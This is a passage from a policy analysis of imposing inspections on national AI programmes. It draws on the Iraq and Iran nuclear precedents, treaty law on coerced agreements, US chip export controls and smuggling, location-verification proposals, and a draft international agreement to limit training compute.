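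Iran also charged that inspection data could guide strikes, which gave it a further reason for caution. UNSCOM's experience shows that spies can misuse an inspectorate, but the IAEA's findings could reach an attacker without any spying, because the agency reports to the Security Council and to a board on which the United States sits. Its report of 27 February described regular vehicle traffic outside the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The attack came the next day. Nothing suggests that the report prompted it, and the agency had used commercial satellite images that anyone could buy. Still, an inspector who tells the board where dangerous material is also tells a government that may bomb it. Limiting who receives the reports would reduce this risk but leave member states less sure of what the inspectors had found.

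Uncertainty about the stockpile may also give Iran bargaining power, according to an article on Lawfare, somewhat as Saddam relied on doubts about his weapons. Before the strikes, Iran's enemies knew from the IAEA's figures how much uranium it had. Afterwards, they had to allow for the possibility that Iran could still use it, and Iran could ask for something in return for settling the question.

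In March 2026, early in the second war, Duelfer considered whether the Iraqi model could work in Iran. He expected the conflict to end with some political agreement and an intrusive inspection system, and wanted governments to decide in advance what they would accept. He made no specific proposal but considered who might run the inspections. A body like UNSCOM would need Security Council approval, which he thought unlikely. The IAEA had the expertise, but it answers to many governments, some with vetoes, and would probably not receive special coercive powers. He found it hard to imagine an American inspectorate without some international involvement. He raised the possibility of using the Board of Peace, which Trump had set up, or creating a new organisation.

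Duelfer also worried that inspections would be difficult and dangerous. War destroys records and scatters equipment, and inspectors might have to enter damaged bunkers amid unexploded weapons and armed groups that no government controls. He concluded that inspections would require American ground troops even if the war did not, and that the risk of casualties would be significant.

The June memorandum gave the United States nothing like the terms imposed on Iraq in 1991. Iraq had to disarm before it could sell oil freely, whereas Iran got an American licence to sell oil within days and kept its uranium pending later talks. Iran could bargain because it had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and because no invasion was imminent. Iraq, too, had kept inspectors out after the December 1998 air strikes until an invasion looked likely. In both countries, bombing ended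 inspections already under way and did not by itself restore them.

Two cases are not many, and Iran's differs from victor-imposed verification in important ways. Nobody conquered Iran. Its duty to accept inspectors came from a safeguards agreement in force since 1974, under a treaty Iran had joined, and not from terms its attackers wrote. Iran had also been reducing its cooperation for four years before the attacks, and might have gone further anyway. The case is evidence that attacks can lead inspectors to lose access they already had, even where the law clearly requires a state to grant it, but it does not show what a defeated Iran would have accepted.

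### What strikes would leave of an AI programme

AI inspectors would start with less information than the IAEA had in Iran. The IAEA could report Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram because its staff had been inspecting the country for decades. No agency inspects any country's AI chips or models, so a coalition that struck first could check its inspectors' later findings only against intelligence estimates and manufacturers' sales records.

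The table sets out, by inference, what a campaign of air strikes might do to a large AI programme.

| Part of the programme | Probable effect of the strikes | What inspectors would face later |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | Heavy damage and a long halt | Damage they could confirm from satellite images |
| Chips inside those buildings | Many losses, some chips worth salvaging | Debris, with no proof of what someone removed beforehand |
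| Chips elsewhere | Little or none | A search without a reliable total |
| Model weights | None, if copies exist elsewhere | A file they could not prove was gone |
| Engineers and their methods | Some deaths, but most of the knowledge survives | People with a new reason to stay silent |
| Logs and inventories | Partial loss | Gaps that the state could blame on the bombs |
| Monitoring equipment, if any | Destruction or loss of power | No record after the date of the attack |

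Strikes would therefore do the most damage to buildings, which inspectors could see most easily anyway. In Iran, the attackers similarly damaged the enrichment plants but lost track of the uranium. A bomb might bury uranium, but it could not reach copies of a model's weights stored abroad.

The effect of a strike would depend heavily on its timing. A strike halfway through a training run could prevent the model from being completed, although developers usually save partial copies as they go, and the state might resume training from one of them elsewhere. A strike the day after the run ended would destroy the training site but not the model. Given the observability problem, the attackers might not know whether the run had finished before they struck.

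Inspectors could lose continuity of knowledge in stages. A government that expected an attack would move chips and copy files, and might stop answering questions about them. The attack would destroy seals, cameras and inventories along with the machines, and any inspectors in the country would leave. The government could then refuse entry for months, citing the danger, and meanwhile use anything it had saved somewhere else.

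Suppose a data centre held 100,000 chips, and inspectors who entered eighteen months after a strike found the remains of 70,000. The other 30,000 could have burned, or the operator could have driven them away the week before the strike. If the operator had moved them and had somewhere to power them, they could by then have completed more than five training runs of 10^26 operations, at the chip speed assumed earlier. The inspectors could not tell from the debris which had happened. UNSCOM faced a milder version of this problem with the bombs that Iraq had blown up.

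The state would probably rebuild in smaller, more scattered sites, since the large ones had proved easy to hit. This would make training less efficient, as the attackers would want, but it would also move the programme away from the very large runs that inspectors can check most easily. The Washington Institute warns about a similar problem in Iran, where components and technical data may be recoverable from the rubble and the attackers will suspect, probably correctly, that Iran is hiding parts of the programme.

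Covert sabotage would cause less destruction, but it could also make later inspections harder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that insiders could tamper with weights and that hackers could cause chips to fail. Because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, the victim might not notice the sabotage, and the saboteurs would find it hard to know whether they had succeeded. If the victim did find out, it would have good reason to distrust foreign inspectors, who would need to attach sensors to its machines or inspect its code.

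Strikes could still help inspectors by destroying nearly all of a country's advanced chips. If neither foreign suppliers nor its own factories could replace them, the few remaining chips that inspectors could not find would matter less. But the attackers would have to hit small sites as well as large ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that MAIM relies on threats, and that carrying one out would already be a failure. Germany, too, disarmed faster under the threat of occupation than during the occupation of the Ruhr. If the coalition wants inspections, its best opportunity would come before it attacks, while the other government still has data centres to save. But it would have to convince that government that accepting inspectors would keep it safe. Iran admitted inspectors to its undamaged sites after the first war, but this did not prevent the second.

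### Would terms signed under attack be binding?

A government that signed an agreement to admit inspectors just after its data centres were bombed might later be able to say, correctly, that the agreement had never been valid. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

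For centuries, states treated peace treaties as binding even when the loser had signed under duress, partly because wars would otherwise have been hard to end. The Treaty of Versailles depended on that rule. The UN Charter changed this in 1945 by banning the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. If the law still upheld treaties imposed by aggressors, it would forbid the attack but let the attacker keep its gains.

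Under this rule, the victim cannot keep only the clauses it likes, and it does not lose the right to object by complying for a while. But the rule covers only unlawful force. A state that defends itself and then imposes terms on the aggressor can hold it to them. Under an express provision of the Convention, its rules do not protect an aggressor from obligations that follow from lawful measures against it.

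The validity of an imposed AI treaty would therefore depend on whether the war was lawful, and a preventive campaign would have a weak case. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a capability that a rival might acquire and then use. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect international norms to move in this direction, but concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as an act of war. By contrast, IAEA member states have already resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the Charter.

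A court might never rule on this, because states can usually avoid international courts. The rule would matter more in politics, where it would give the inspected government a respectable reason to expel the inspectors once it felt strong enough, and friendly states a reason not to help enforce the terms. Iran already uses treaty law this way, although not Article 52. Najafi relied on two other provisions of the Vienna Convention, which let a state suspend its duties when events make them impossible or when circumstances change fundamentally. He treated the June memorandum as valid, which makes sense given how much it offered Iran, and accused the United States of violating it.

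Iraq's obligations did not have this problem because they did not depend on a treaty. The Security Council had authorised the war and then imposed the terms in a resolution that bound Iraq under the Charter, whether or not its government freely agreed. A coalition that wanted lawful one-sided inspections after a preventive campaign would need the same kind of resolution. It could not get one against China or the United States, because each could veto it.

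## After a crisis without a war: pressure through chips, trade and alarm

A coalition might also get inspectors into a country without attacking it. If other governments traced an AI disaster or near-disaster to one country, for instance because a model developed there had helped someone start an epidemic, they could threaten that country's trade unless it opened its data centres. Chip suppliers could apply similar pressure without any disaster, because most countries buy their AI chips abroad and suppliers can attach conditions to sales. Either way, the state would accept one-sided inspection because refusing would do it too much harm, so this would still be victor-imposed verification even though nobody had won a war.

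The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Sanctions had damaged Iran's economy, and Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection in return for relief. The governments negotiating with Iran accepted no comparable limits or inspections. Iran did bargain over the terms, though, and the deal began to fail when the United States withdrew in 2018.

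Alarm without that kind of economic pressure has achieved less. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving World Health Organization investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors to look into the origins of Covid-19. China, Australia's largest customer, soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and later on Australian wine. The investigators went to Wuhan in 2021 on terms China had agreed to, and some complained that they could not see raw patient data.

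An AI disaster might also lead other governments to want to inspect the United States, the coalition's leading member, because the largest data centres are American and a dangerous model could easily come from there. Dependence on chips is therefore the more reliable source of pressure for the coalition, and the United States already uses it.

### What export controls deny

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, while placing no such limit on its own companies. It also restricts sales of the machines that make these chips. Neither restriction requires China's consent. Epoch AI expects the limits on machines to keep China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, at roughly a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC aims to start 1.6-nanometre production by 2028.

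The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the controls. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), says BIS relies on trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers (end-use checks). Officials have also secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

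Smugglers still get many chips through. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, nine times the hypothetical gap of 50,000 chips discussed earlier. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from detected smuggling. Some detected cases are large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that sent Russia more than 8,000 AI chips through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

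Chinese companies can also use foreign chips without smuggling them. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even if that company is outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that such subsidiaries may have been able to buy chips without licences for 18 months, although American officials dispute that the loophole existed. Chinese companies get more computing power by renting it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates that China remotely uses foreign computing power equivalent to one million H100 chips this year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026.

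A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close part of this route. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule restricts exports to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, and requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion.

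Renting chips abroad gets around the controls, but a coalition could inspect those chips much more easily than chips in China. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia depends on the data centre's operator, which is subject to Malaysian law and usually relies on American suppliers. The coalition could ask the operator for logs without asking Beijing. If the new rule pushes the work back to China, where chips are scarcer, the work will probably slow down, but the coalition will also see less of it.

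### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location signals. In November, negotiators were still considering whether to include the act in the annual defence bill.

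The main candidate is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because networks also cause delays, and an unplugged chip does not reply at all. The method can therefore confirm that most chips are where they should be, leaving officials to investigate the rest.

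Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five types of location check and found that only pings and physical inspections were secure enough. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends pings supplemented by a few inspections.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

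Some critics who share the bill's aims think it is too weak. Shao (2026), in a law-journal note, objects to its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's audits would be "periodic", so an owner could move chips before one took place. German factories could nearly always prepare for the Control Commission's inspections too.

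The bill has one safeguard that UNSCOM lacked. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it, companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This resembles the filters Daley proposes for inspectors. But a foreign buyer would still have to trust an American company to keep the data from American spies.

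None of these methods reveals what a chip is doing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who is using it and for what purpose. A supplier can refuse a sale on its own, and pings can locate the chips it does sell. Finding out whether those chips are training a forbidden model generally requires access to the data centre, which the buyer's government can refuse.

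Huawei's site at Horinger shows how much an outsider can learn without permission. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI made its November estimate. Epoch AI bought satellite images and worked out how much power each building could handle from the number, type and size of its cooling units. It left out one group of buildings because they had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which of the others were running. Epoch AI used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside.

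They estimate that Horinger has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the largest American site, and are 90 percent confident that the figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. On the assumptions used earlier for the missing chips, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eleven weeks at the bottom of that range and three weeks at the top. The images cannot show whether it is doing any training, because the same buildings could be used to answer customers' questions.

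### Could chip sales buy inspection?

Suppliers can withhold chips, but they can also offer them in exchange for access. In October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department announced that it would restrict trade with foreign companies whose governments prevented end-use checks. China, which had been delaying these checks, allowed some, and within months the department lifted restrictions on about two dozen Chinese companies. American officials only checked what had happened to particular goods, but China admitted them because refusing would have hurt its companies.

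*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from early 2025, would extend this principle by giving companies easier access to foreign markets if they built in better security. It cites an American licensing scheme that required large buyers to show that their chips had stayed in the approved country, though the Trump administration abandoned the scheme a few months later. The proposal excludes China and Russia because they might defeat the security measures, so it would obtain assurance mainly from countries that worry the United States less.

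Those countries could still matter a lot, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil also have few alternatives to American chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad. A government with no frontier laboratory of its own would have little to hide from inspectors, so a coalition could probably get into its data centres in return for modest concessions.

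China would ask for much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The council uses this to argue against selling the chips, but the estimate also suggests how much China might concede to get them. Iraq needed permission to sell its oil year after year, but chips keep working after delivery, so a country that had received three million could expel the inspectors and continue using them. The coalition could reduce this risk by delivering chips in instalments, or by renting out computing power that it could switch off.

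Selling chips to China would not necessarily keep it dependent, either. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the American decision to sell H200s to China eases the country's chip shortage in the short term but does not appear to have changed its drive to make its own. A demand for inspections would probably strengthen that drive.

Based on Epoch AI's figures, the coalition appears to have some years before China can do without foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times the entire Chinese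 supply in 2028, it would reach about 11 percent.

These percentages measure competitiveness, but a coalition worried about a single dangerous model should look at the absolute amount of computing power. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips Huawei produces in 2026 could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, about the size of this year's largest, in 33 days. That assumes Chinese companies could connect all those chips in one system, which would be very difficult, and that the software worked as well as Nvidia's, which it does not yet. But they would need fewer chips if they were willing to wait a few months. Chinese-made chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Chip denial can keep China behind, but it probably cannot stop China from training a model at today's frontier scale.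 A Chinese government that cared more about having such a model than about keeping pace with American companies would have little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for chips.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also offers access to chips in exchange for inspection, but under it the United States would accept inspection too.

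Under the draft, members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Within 120 days they would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a facility open to inspectors, who would monitor its use continuously. The limit is 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The drafters concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site, and neither could remove data or storage devices.

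The United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. A challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, would need the whole council's approval, so neither power could face one against its will. Each could still use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Other member countries would have no veto, so the draft is largely one-sided for them, though it is reciprocal between the United States and China.

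The draft is harsher on states that refuse to join. By default, members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If a state, member or not, appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft forbids using these actions to annex territory or change a government. A member that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters, so it would lose much of its AI industry.

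The draft cites UNSCOM and the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as precedents. It says that precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they will work. That caution is necessary here, since UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq after the bombing. The draft also acknowledges that no government is yet willing to adopt the plan and that the plan would give up the American lead in AI.

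### What inspections states have accepted

At a two-day research event on arms control and AI in April 2026, several teams analysed a database of agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, each inspected the other in 95 percent of cases. For example, a team of thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In treaties with more members, international organisations supplied the inspectors for 47.4 percent of the mechanisms.

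Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that international bodies handled nine of the thirteen mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator, but only 21 percent of mechanisms overall. Thirteen is a small number, but the result makes sense because a state can more easily dismiss a rival's accusation. The pattern suggests that an inspected state might tolerate searches by an international inspectorate better than searches by the coalition's own officials.

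An international inspectorate would have trouble hiring, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The cheapest solution would be to borrow engineers from the coalition's companies, but that would bring back the risk of intelligence capture. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that states have not used formal challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. They suggest letting unusual readings, for example of computing activity, trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

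In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provided for verification. The scores reflected, among other things, the number of checks, how much access inspectors got and whether inspections happened automatically. Treaties covering the most dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, including the Biological Weapons Convention at 18.82. START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. The researchers attribute these high scores to "political symmetry", since both sides wanted rigorous checks and could insist on them.

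The JCPOA came fourth with a score of 48.82, but it was not symmetrical, since only Iran faced inspection. Wan and colleagues include it among their examples of symmetry, but it better fits the explanation that a state will accept intrusive inspection if it badly wants what it gets in return. The score measures what an agreement provided for, not how long it lasted. The database contains agreements, so it is a poor guide to what a government would put up with under an ultimatum.

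### Could imposed terms become shared ones?

An inspected state that expected to make its own chips by the 2030s would have good reason to wait. A coalition that wanted inspections to continue after that would have to offer something other than chips, and the most obvious offer is to be inspected too.

The state imposing inspections could start by opening some of its own civilian data centres. Since 1980, a voluntary agreement has let the IAEA inspect American civilian nuclear plants, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The United States gave up little because it kept its weapons sites closed. A similar arrangement for AI might partly answer the complaint about unequal treatment, but the inspected state would soon notice if the most important laboratories stayed closed.

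A shared limit on training would be a far larger concession. At the speeds assumed earlier, Horinger could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the most the draft agreement allows, in under nine hours, and Colossus 2 could do it in about 37 minutes. Under a common cap, Colossus 2's extra chips could still serve customers and run more AI agents, but they could not train a larger model. The stronger side would lose the main advantage of having more chips, so it would probably agree only if it had come to fear its own models or expected to lose its lead anyway.

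The coalition would also have to share control of the rules. If an inspected state had no vote on the governing body, its rivals could change the limits at will, and even a vote might not protect it without a veto. The state would also want assurance that nobody would sabotage its data centres once inspectors had mapped them. A promise alone would be unconvincing after the sabotage of Iran's inspected nuclear sites.

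Even if the coalition conceded all of this, its inspectors would already have spent years learning about the other state's methods, and no concession could undo that. The inspected state might demand years of access to American laboratories in return, which the coalition would regard as espionage. Inspectors from a neutral organisation who reported only whether a state was complying would reduce this problem for both sides, and would be easier to introduce at the beginning than after a decade of one-sided inspection.

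The coalition would have the most to offer while its chips were still far ahead, but would also feel the least pressure to offer anything. To address this, the original terms could set a date for shared inspections and let the inspected state suspend visits to its own sites if the coalition had not opened comparable ones by then.
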